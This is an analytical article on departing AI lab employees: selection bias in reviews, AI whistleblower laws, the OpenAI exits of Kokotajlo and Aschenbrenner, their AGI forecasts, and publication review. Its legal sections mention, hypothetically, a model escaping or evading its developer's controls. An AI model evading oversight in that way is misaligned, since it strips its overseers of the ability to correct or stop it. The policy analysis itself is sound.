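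### Who bothers to write a review

Loosening a contract allows people to say more, but it does not make those who speak representative, because speaking still depends on wanting to. The formula for the two hypothetical labs included this effect as the ratio of speaking rates, with an invented value of 10.

Marinescu, Klein and colleagues came close to measuring it in *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*. Glassdoor lets first-time visitors see three items, then asks for a review before showing more. People who write one at that point do so to see more, whereas people who post without a prompt presumably have an opinion they want to share. The researchers compared the two groups in 188,623 US reviews from 2013 to 2016, adjusting for characteristics such as the reviewer's age and education and the employer's industry and size.

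Volunteers were 1.4 percentage points more likely than prompted reviewers to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five, so their average rating was 0.035 stars higher. This small difference was enough to change how industries ranked. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing among prompted reviewers and below it among volunteers.

These differences imply a speaking ratio much smaller than 10. If 14% of prompted reviewers gave one star, about the same share as in the other study, then 15.4% of volunteers did, and volunteers' odds of giving one star were about 1.1 times as high. A similar calculation for five-star reviews, starting from 32%, gives about 1.2. The true ratios could be larger, because the prompted reviewers had also chosen to visit the website, and unhappy employees looking for another job are more likely to do that.

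The researchers recruited 639 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They required half of them to review their main employer and let the other half decline and still receive the basic 20-cent payment. Some people in each half were offered an incentive, either a little extra money or an appeal to help other workers. With no incentive, 67% of those with a choice wrote a review. An extra 15 cents raised this to 84%, while an extra 5 cents made no clear difference.

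The volunteers were more negative than the people who had to review, rather than more extreme in both directions. The researchers suggested that some companies encourage contented staff to post on Glassdoor, which companies could not do in the experiment. The comparison without incentives had only about fifty people in each group, and the difference between their rating distributions was not statistically significant at the 5% level. With incentives, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between volunteers and the rest.

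For AI labs, the most useful finding is the direction of the bias. Enthusiasts as well as critics were overrepresented among Glassdoor reviewers, whereas former lab employees in the news are mostly alarmed. This may be partly because many of a lab's enthusiasts still work there and promote its products.

The size of the bias is harder to apply to people who leave labs. An anonymous review takes a few minutes, so people with mild opinions may bother to write one. Someone who publicly condemns a former employer can lose friends and future jobs. Most people with mild opinions will not take that risk, so the ratio for lab leavers should be well above 1.2, though the Glassdoor data don't show that it is as high as 10.

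The researchers also asked 101 people who they thought was likely to post reviews. The respondents knew that people with very good or very bad experiences post more often, and rated moderate reviews as the most representative. But knowing this doesn't tell a reader which way to correct the average, and the same goes for someone reading an Anthropic employee's resignation letter. The experiment suggests that asking everyone works better. If a lab or an outside body asked every departing employee the same short questions and most answered, the results would be more informative than any number of volunteered letters.

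### Which disclosures about AI the law protects

The signatories of the June 2024 open letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect reports of lawbreaking, did not help them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the risks the signatories feared "weren't illegal yet". Lawmakers have since written rules specifically for AI developers. California has a law in force, the US Congress has a bill, and the European Union has applied its general whistleblower rules to its AI Act.

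| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Introduced May 2025; still a bill in August 2026 | In force; the AI Act's original timetable extended it to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026 |
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
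| What | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's own rules | Violations of federal law related to AI, or failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely ones |
| To whom | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with power to act | The employer or a public authority; the public under certain conditions |

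California's *SB 53* applies to frontier developers, roughly companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It prohibits them from punishing a covered employee for making a protected report, and from using a contract to prevent such reports. An employee who sues needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also temporarily stop the punishment while the case is pending, and must consider whether other employees would be frightened into silence when deciding whether to do so.

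SB 53's definitions are narrow, however. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model also has to be doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or escaping its developer's control. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents is not a covered employee. That person can still report a violation of SB 53 under California's older whistleblower law, but SB 53 does not protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

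Before OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, she had opposed the "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Those concerns are serious, but they would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the law would not have made OpenAI prove that it had another reason for dismissing her.

The law's future also depends on Congress. In June 2026, House members introduced a bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so such a freeze could suspend its protections unless Congress exempted them.

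### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to its labour committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

It covers more people than California's does, including former employees and staff whose jobs have nothing to do with safety. Employees cannot sign away their right to make protected disclosures. Someone who wins a retaliation case can get their job back and double the pay they lost.

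Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, supported the bill but listed several weaknesses. An employee reporting a danger might have to prove both that it existed and that the company had failed to respond appropriately, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. Employees who reported that a company had broken a state AI law, such as SB 53, would get no federal protection. Neither would researchers at outside organisations that test a lab's models before release, though they may see evidence that the lab has misreported results.

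Equity is another gap. Gitau and colleagues cited self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. They thought the bill would probably let a whistleblower recover vested equity, but courts have not settled whether lost pay includes unvested equity. A senior employee would have to decide whether to report a problem without knowing the answer. People on work visas could lose their right to live in the United States along with their jobs, and the bill offers them no special protection.

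The bill also deals with a contract only after someone has spoken. An employee who wrongly believes that a non-disclosure agreement forbids any report will never learn that it is unenforceable. Gitau and colleagues proposed banning contract terms that discourage reporting, copying the SEC rule behind the complaint against OpenAI. The Glassdoor study suggests that this could matter, since news coverage of the agreements seemed to account for part of the effect it found. People may need to hear that the rules have changed before they behave differently.

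### Would any of these rules protect a public forecast?

Suppose that Jacob Coxon had published his resignation post while still working at Anthropic, and the company had fired him for it.

SB 53 would not have protected him, because a post addressed to everyone is not a report to any of the listed people. He also may not have been a covered employee, because he worked on training models. The federal bill would have covered him as an employee, but it does not protect statements to the press or the public. The belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon is also not evidence that a company has broken a law. To show a danger under either text, he would have needed something much more specific, such as test results showing that a particular model can evade its developer's controls.

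The EU rules come closest. The EU whistleblower directive protects people who go public if they have already told an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within a set time, usually three months. They can also go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that an authority would retaliate against them or conceal the evidence. But the directive only covers information about breaches of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a researcher who learned that a lab had faked its assessment could qualify, but one who only thought that AGI would arrive by 2028 would not. The directive may also do little for an employee in San Francisco, since it relies on the national laws of EU countries to prevent retaliation.

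Gitau and colleagues recommended adding similar conditions for public disclosure to the federal bill. They called direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in US whistleblower law, but the law for federal employees has protected it in some cases. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal fired for telling a reporter about a plan to cut security on flights. No comparable federal protection covers AI lab staff in general.

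The distinction between an authority and everyone else also affects the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside organisation. As safety staff, they may well have been covered employees under SB 53. But an outside organisation is not on the list of recipients in either that law or the federal bill, however serious the information. Their legal position would have been stronger if they had taken the same material to the Attorney General.

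These laws address only part of the silence they are meant to end. In some places, a former employee now has somewhere to report a specific danger, but the laws do nothing for one who wants to tell the public that most colleagues are frightened.

### Reporting inside the labs

Whistleblower laws could reduce the number of public warnings, because an employee who trusts an internal channel may use it and stay. Hirschman would have called this voice in place of exit. The California Legislature required large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. They must give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports every quarter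 with their officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses.

Whether people use such a channel depends on whether they trust it, and outsiders can judge its rules only if the company publishes them. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit founded by Karl Koch, has campaigned for other labs to publish theirs. It also runs a service that lets lab employees anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. Employees may need such advice because the legal tests depend on judgments that are hard to make alone, such as whether a danger is "specific and substantial".

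For outsiders trying to learn what people who stay at the labs think, the most promising part of SB 53 may be the Attorney General's duty to publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports each year from 1 January 2027. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. A large number of reports would show that many people who had stayed were worried enough to contact the state. A small number would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that few people had seen a danger that met the law's definition, that those who had seen one had raised it inside the company, or that they were still afraid to report it.

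## Two departures from OpenAI in April 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo resigns and Leopold Aschenbrenner is dismissed

Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in April 2024, a few weeks before Piper made OpenAI's exit agreement public. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, who was on the superalignment team. Both men worked on the dangers of very capable AI, thought AGI could arrive around 2027, and went on to write some of the field's most widely read forecasts. Kokotajlo had been giving dated predictions since before he joined, so readers can check whether leaving changed them.

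### Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2018 to 2026

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's forecasts up to January 2026. He founded the project, a small forecasting group, after leaving OpenAI. His colleague Eli Lifland compiled the list, largely from public statements. Each date is a median, meaning Kokotajlo thought the event was as likely to happen before it as after. The medians for 2018 and early 2020 are rough because Lifland estimated them from the only figures Kokotajlo had given, a 30% chance in 2018 and a 40% chance in 2020 that machines would match human intelligence by 2040.

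| Date | Where he was | Median | What he was forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Not yet at OpenAI | About 2070 | Machines as intelligent as people |
| Early 2020 | Not yet at OpenAI | About 2050 | Machines as intelligent as people |
| November 2020 | Not yet at OpenAI | 2030 | A "point of no return", after which people can no longer change the outcome |
| August 2021 | Not yet at OpenAI | 2029 | His "AI timelines", undefined |
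| December 2022 | OpenAI | 2027 | His "AI timelines", undefined |
| November 2023 | OpenAI | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely |
| February 2024 | OpenAI | 2027 | AGI |
| January 2025 | Left OpenAI | 2027 | AGI |
| April 2025 | AI Futures Project | 2028 | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development |
| August 2025 | AI Futures Project | End of 2029 | AGI |
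| January 2026 | AI Futures Project | December 2030 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| April 2026 | AI Futures Project | Mid-2028 | An automated coder |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | November 2027 | An automated coder |

The group counts AI as an automated coder if a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI should reach that milestone well before it beats top experts at nearly everything, so the change of milestone accounts for about a year of the two-and-a-half-year fall from December 2030 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the like-for-like change as late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the 20-year drop during 2020 probably has the same cause, because a point of no return could come before machines match people.

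*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the group's latest forecast. All six authors, including Kokotajlo, now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

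Even allowing for the changing definitions, most of the shift in Kokotajlo's forecast came before he joined OpenAI. The project gives both early and late 2022 as his starting date. His median fell from 2029 to 2027 at about that time. He may have seen unreleased models that persuaded him, but ChatGPT had also just appeared and outsiders were revising their forecasts too. His median then stayed at 2027 until he resigned and for most of the following year.

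Being silenced by OpenAI doesn't explain Kokotajlo's AGI timeline. He discussed his forecasts openly while he worked there. Two months before he resigned, he said he expected to need his money within three years because he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50% by then. If OpenAI had been keeping him from stating his real forecast, one would expect him to give an earlier date after he left, but his dates got later throughout 2025.

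### The 2021 essay

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like*. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. He wrote a story about AI in 2022, then continued it year by year to 2026, treating the events of each year as settled before writing the next.

Kokotajlo reviewed the essay with the journalist Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), and she called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". He had written that people would pay for chatbots, that the United States and China would use export controls to fight over chips, and that by 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer before answering. He had also predicted that AI assistants would finally become useful in 2026.

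He also wrongly expected AI propaganda to spread widely and the internet to split into separate political territories. He mistakenly thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and that nobody would train a substantially bigger model that year. In his story, developers created AI agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but real developers used maths, programming and web-research problems. He was sometimes too cautious, as when he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026. He told Collier that the real number was already in the billions.

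Kokotajlo was judging the accuracy of his own story with an interviewer who admired it, and neither had set a scoring rule in advance. A story with that many details will get some right, and Kokotajlo said he had been lucky with the exact years. But he had no access to a lab's unreleased models when he wrote it, and he told Collier he had reasoned through what people could do with existing technology. His reputation as a forecaster therefore owes little to what he learned at OpenAI.

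Lifland's median in 2021 for AI that would transform the world was much later, at 2060. He recalled that he had been discounting the views of people in AI and AI safety because he thought they were "biased toward / selected for short timelines", which amounts to correcting for selection. His timelines later shortened, largely because AI progressed faster than he expected, and his median for AGI was 2038 by January 2024 and 2032 by that December. The gap between the two men's medians had shrunk from 31 years to about five, almost entirely because Lifland's had moved.

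AGI has not arrived, so this does not prove that Kokotajlo was right. Lifland attributed one of his revisions partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, so some of the agreement in their group may have come from people influencing each other.

### What Kokotajlo said only after he resigned

Kokotajlo's statements about OpenAI changed after he left. *OpenAI #8*, an issue of Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, reprinted the statement Kokotajlo posted on 4 June 2024. Kokotajlo wrote that he had resigned "after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly" in building AGI. He had joined in the hope that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but it "never made this pivot".

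The New York Times reported that in 2023, the year before he resigned, Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Hirschman's account of exit and voice would lead one to expect him to leave after complaining without much result. The evidence for the conversation comes from Kokotajlo himself, but his claim is specific and names someone who could have denied it.

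His criticism became more detailed over the summer. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what could be published. He thought the company was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He also said that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had seemed to be consolidating power since November 2023, though he acknowledged that he couldn't see what happened behind the scenes. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate.

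Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, disagreed. He wrote in June that everyone in the field who cared about AGI risk had "basically been free to care about it in public, since forever", with the support of lab leaders, as long as they did not share confidential information. Mowshowitz doubted that confidentiality was the only limit. Kokotajlo's record on forecasts fits Achiam's description quite well. It is also compatible with a chilling effect, because a company can tolerate a researcher's gloomy comments on a forum while making it hard to publish a paper under its name.

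Kokotajlo had given his AI timeline publicly for years, so he did not need to leave OpenAI to repeat it. His criticism of the company's conduct became public only after he left, although he had raised at least part of it privately. This fits well with the explanation that working there had kept him from speaking publicly.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement so that he would be free to criticize OpenAI and, as he understood its terms, gave up his vested equity by doing so. He and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that being able to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

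In May OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, so Kokotajlo's refusal to sign probably cost him much less than he had expected in April. His willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he meant what he said. It also makes him unusual, since almost everyone else signed, and some of them may have agreed with him but had less to live on.

### Aschenbrenner's security memo and dismissal

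Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University in 2021, worked for the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and then spent about a year at OpenAI. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Their source was an unnamed person with knowledge of the situation, and they could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked. They described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever.

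Aschenbrenner told his side in June, in a long interview with his friend, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* and Mowshowitz describe his account in detail.

By that account, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or research secrets. He gave it to some colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to two or so board members. The board then pressed the company's leaders about security, and the leaders were angry with him. The human resources department gave him an official warning and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, told him that worrying about espionage by the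 Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner several months later. During its investigation, a company lawyer asked about his views on AGI, security and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team "were loyal to the company" and what he had been doing when the board tried to remove Altman.

OpenAI's main stated reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a leak. The previous year he had written a brainstorming document about safety and security on the way to AGI, and NDTV quoted him as saying he had sent it to "three external researchers for feedback". He said he had removed the sensitive parts and that sharing drafts like this was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had already said publicly that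 it wanted to solve the problem of aligning very capable AI within four years, which implied a similar date.

OpenAI also accused Aschenbrenner of not being forthcoming, because he could not remember who had received the document, and of discussing AI policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. He says the company told him outright that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the security memo.

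OpenAI has said much less than Aschenbrenner about his dismissal. It did not respond to Transformer. In July 2024 a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. Her statement contradicts his account of the memo. The company has not published the warning, the document it called a leak or any record of the meeting at which it dismissed him.

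Aschenbrenner has a motive to present himself as a whistleblower, and only his side has given details. Still, OpenAI's own files could disprove several parts of his account, such as the warning and the lawyer's questions, and he volunteered that he could have been more diplomatic. A plausible middle position is that he broke a confidentiality rule that many colleagues also broke, and that the company enforced it against him because of the memo. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 made a similar complaint.

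Aschenbrenner's financial position differed from Kokotajlo's. He was dismissed just short of his "cliff", the date, usually a year after joining, when an employee's first equity vests, so he had no vested equity to lose. OpenAI offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed the exit documents, and he refused. Unlike the people OpenAI asked to sign to keep units they already owned, he would have received something new. Mowshowitz pointed out that this makes the offer a more ordinary bargain, even if the timing of the dismissal looks suspicious.

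### The staff letter of November 2023

The lawyer's question about the board referred to a five-day crisis that began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. About 95% of the company's roughly 770 employees signed an open letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

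Aschenbrenner did not sign the letter. He told Patel that he agreed the board should resign, but that the letter did not call for an independent replacement, and that there was pressure to sign. According to Transformer, he was one of very few employees who did not sign, and many of the other non-signers had left by June 2024.

A signature on a letter like this is a poor measure of private opinion. Colleagues could see who had signed, and employees expected Altman to remember if he came back. They also had a financial reason to sign, since their equity would have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed. Sutskever signed even though, as a board member, he had taken part in the decision to remove Altman.

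The 95% figure is consistent with very different levels of support. If 90% of staff sincerely wanted Altman back and half of the others signed under pressure, 95% would sign. The same share would sign if only 60% wanted him back and seven in eight of the others gave in to pressure. Mowshowitz similarly argued that if staff signed to protect themselves, the approval figure means nothing. This goes a little too far. Staff could not have produced such a letter if most of them had been glad to see Altman go, because then nobody would have feared being left off it.

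The letter is better evidence about the norms at OpenAI than about what people believed. Aschenbrenner disagreed only slightly with the signatories, and months later a lawyer was asking him about his conduct that week. If his account is accurate, OpenAI treated a minor disagreement as a sign of disloyalty, and other employees would have noticed. Such norms would keep worried people quiet, as the silence explanation requires, and push out those who would not go along, as in Schneider's model. Many who refused to sign later left, which fits that model, though some may have left willingly because they disliked how the crisis had ended.

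Kokotajlo said that Altman's return and the removal of directors who cared about AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal" for him. He had been thinking of leaving before that and told Goldman he should have.

### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024, about two months after his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that spread far beyond the AI industry. He argued that AGI, by which he meant AI models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, was plausible by 2027.

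He reached this forecast by extending trends. Developers were using more computing power to train models every year, and better algorithms were making that computing power go further. He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means removing limitations that keep a model from using its existing abilities, for example by giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. He argued that once AI could do AI research, companies could run huge numbers of automated researchers, and he expected superintelligence to follow within a few years. He also predicted that the US government would eventually take over the work through what he called "The Project".

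Aschenbrenner wrote that his essays drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, not on OpenAI's secrets. Many readers presumably gave his forecast extra weight because he had worked at OpenAI, but by his own description an outsider could have produced it. Working there probably gave him a better sense of which trends its staff took seriously, but it would also have surrounded him with colleagues who already expected AGI soon.

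The explanation that leaving frees people to speak fits Aschenbrenner's forecast less well than the explanation that it selects for unusual views. His timeline was close to his team's planning assumption, which OpenAI had published. But his dismissal did free him to write at length about government control of AI, which he says was one of the subjects OpenAI had objected to his discussing with outsiders.

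Mowshowitz noticed that when Aschenbrenner explained his departure he hardly mentioned AI escaping human control. He talked mainly about spies, data centres in the Middle East and OpenAI breaking its promise of computing power to the superalignment team. He then started an investment fund based on his thesis, according to Fortune (2025). The fund was worth about $1.5 billion by October 2025 and made money if AI advanced quickly, so he had a financial interest in other people sharing his view. Kokotajlo's group wrote in November 2026 that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of the most capable AI. The two men had nearly the same timeline but drew very different conclusions from it, so a reader can't infer a former employee's conclusions just from knowing that they expect AGI soon.

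### Were they unusual at OpenAI?

Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained in August 2024. He said the departures were uncoordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." If his count is right, nearly half the group had left within months. Goldman named ten of those who had left, including Leike and two co-founders, Sutskever and John Schulman.

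By that measure, leaving was almost as common as staying. Kokotajlo's resignation and his worry about the company's direction would not have made him stand out among OpenAI's safety staff, but they would have made him stand out more in the company as a whole. If the rest of the company lost 15% of its people over the same period, which is a guess, the safety staff left at about three times the rate of everyone else. That is a stronger exit selection than in the hypothetical divided lab, where the ratio was 2.

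The count has weaknesses. It comes from a critic and depends on his judgment of who worked on AGI safety, a category with no clear boundary. Some former members of the dissolved superalignment team moved to other teams and continued similar work. Reasons for leaving also varied. Kokotajlo suspected that most of those who left shared his views but said he could not speak for all of them. Schulman, who went to Anthropic, said his departure did not reflect a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI.

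Fewer people spoke publicly than left. By late August at least four people who had worked on safety at OpenAI had publicly criticised the company: Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner, Leike and William Saunders. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI's objections to a California AI safety bill "do not seem in good faith", and Leike had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If all four belong to the 14 or so who left, about 29% spoke, compared with 20% in the invented example. OpenAI's exit agreement had only recently stopped binding most people.

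The departures also make it harder to learn anything by asking those who stayed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the original 30 were alarmed and that 12 of them left, along with two of the other ten. A survey of the remaining 16 in August 2024 would then have found half of them alarmed, compared with two-thirds of the original group at the start of the year. Someone comparing Kokotajlo with the remaining staff would have overestimated how unusual he had been as an employee.

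Kokotajlo thought the people still at the company were subject to another distortion. He told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view there depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives, so it was not surprising that companies concluded it would be good for humanity if they won the race to AGI. Lifland's remark about spending time with people who had shorter timelines suggests that Kokotajlo's own group is open to the same criticism.

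### How people with short and long timelines did in 2025

People with unusual views can be right, and by late 2026 there was some evidence about whether people who expected AGI soon were bad forecasters. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people had predicted AI progress up to the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran the survey and recruited respondents mostly through social media and its newsletter. About half expected that by 2030 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040.

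| What they predicted | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
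| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the technical tests, greatly underestimated revenue and expected the public to worry more than it did. Epoch AI then compared people who expected AGI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five technical tests, the average score was −0.014 for the short-timeline group and +0.059 for the others, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least that big would appear by chance 39% of the time. There was no sign that expecting AGI soon made people better or worse at predicting the next year.

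The comparison can't show whether Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner were right about 2027. Hardly anyone in the survey believed AGI was 30 years away, so the "long" group would count as short-timeline forecasters in most other settings. One year of test scores is also weak evidence about AGI. Epoch AI noted that some people with long timelines expect fast progress on tests but doubt that it translates into useful work. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project helped write the analysis, though the result did not particularly favor its side.

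Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more varied groups over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. People who heavily discounted lab insiders' views during this period because they thought labs attract believers would have been further from the truth.

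Kokotajlo's forecasting record since leaving is mixed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. He and his co-authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, a difference many journalists missed. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo had lengthened his forecasts in 2025 before shortening them again.

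In November there was a surprise in the other direction. METR, the testing organisation that Barnes founded, estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which was five months ahead of their scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had used a distribution that put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The evidence that changed his views most in 2026 came from Anthropic, where he had never worked, by way of METR.

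Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also took METR's findings seriously and agreed that timelines should shorten, but was more cautious, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The group's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies hold back development next year, as the group wants, 2027 could end without anyone learning whether the forecast was right.

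## Researchers who said they left in order to publish freely

Daniel Kokotajlo posted his AGI forecasts freely while he worked at OpenAI, but he said staff there found it hard to publish research on the risks of AGI. Other researchers have since complained about similar limits, and some gave them as a reason for leaving. They left after May 2024, when OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, so the limits they describe come from publication review instead. Labs can ask employees to change a paper, delay it or refuse it, which can keep an awkward result from the public without any threat to the author's equity.

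### Miles Brundage and OpenAI's publication review

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years. In his last role, senior adviser for AGI readiness, he told executives and the board how well prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. He explained his resignation in an October 2024 essay, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wanted to publish more freely and be less biased, and he had already told the executives what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

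He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, with reviewers looking at its publications "from so many different angles", that he struggled to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's policy, but "for me the constraints have become too much". His complaint is credible because he had helped write the rules as well as worked under them, and he accused nobody of bad faith. It is also limited, since he named no finding that OpenAI had blocked and pointed out that he had already published on all six of the topics he planned to study next. He expected to differ from his former employer mainly in the angle he took and how fast he could publish.

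His later work supports this. In 2020, while at OpenAI, Brundage was the lead author of a report that recommended research into outside audits of AI systems. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of the labs. He did change his mind about forecasting AI progress. He used to argue that it was not the best use of people's time, because most good policies did not depend on exact dates, but by 2024 he thought most policymakers would not act unless they saw the situation as urgent. He did not suggest that he had been hiding this view.

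His tone towards OpenAI changed more. In the farewell essay he recommended working there to most people who could. The following March he publicly accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it had released in stages as a precaution. In a new document, the company had described that approach as outsized caution. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that the caution had been sensible, a criticism that a current employee would have found hard to post.

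The essay's most quoted claim was that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. Brundage wrote that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, he was saying publicly what they accepted privately, as the silence explanation predicts. He thanked Sam Altman and Jason Kwon for comments on earlier drafts, so both probably had a chance to object. But an executive could easily agree that OpenAI was unprepared for a system it had not yet built, and Brundage treated whether the company was on track to be ready in time as a separate question.

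Leaving also changed how people heard him. He believed AI was improving very quickly and that governments needed to hurry, and he complained that people often dismissed such claims as hype when they came from industry. He could have said this without resigning, as AI executives constantly do, but he resigned partly so that people would believe it. Independence was hard to secure even then, because OpenAI offered his new organisation money, free use of its models and early access to new ones. He had not decided whether to accept. The company promised not to review his work, but a group that relies on such gifts has a reason to soften its criticism.

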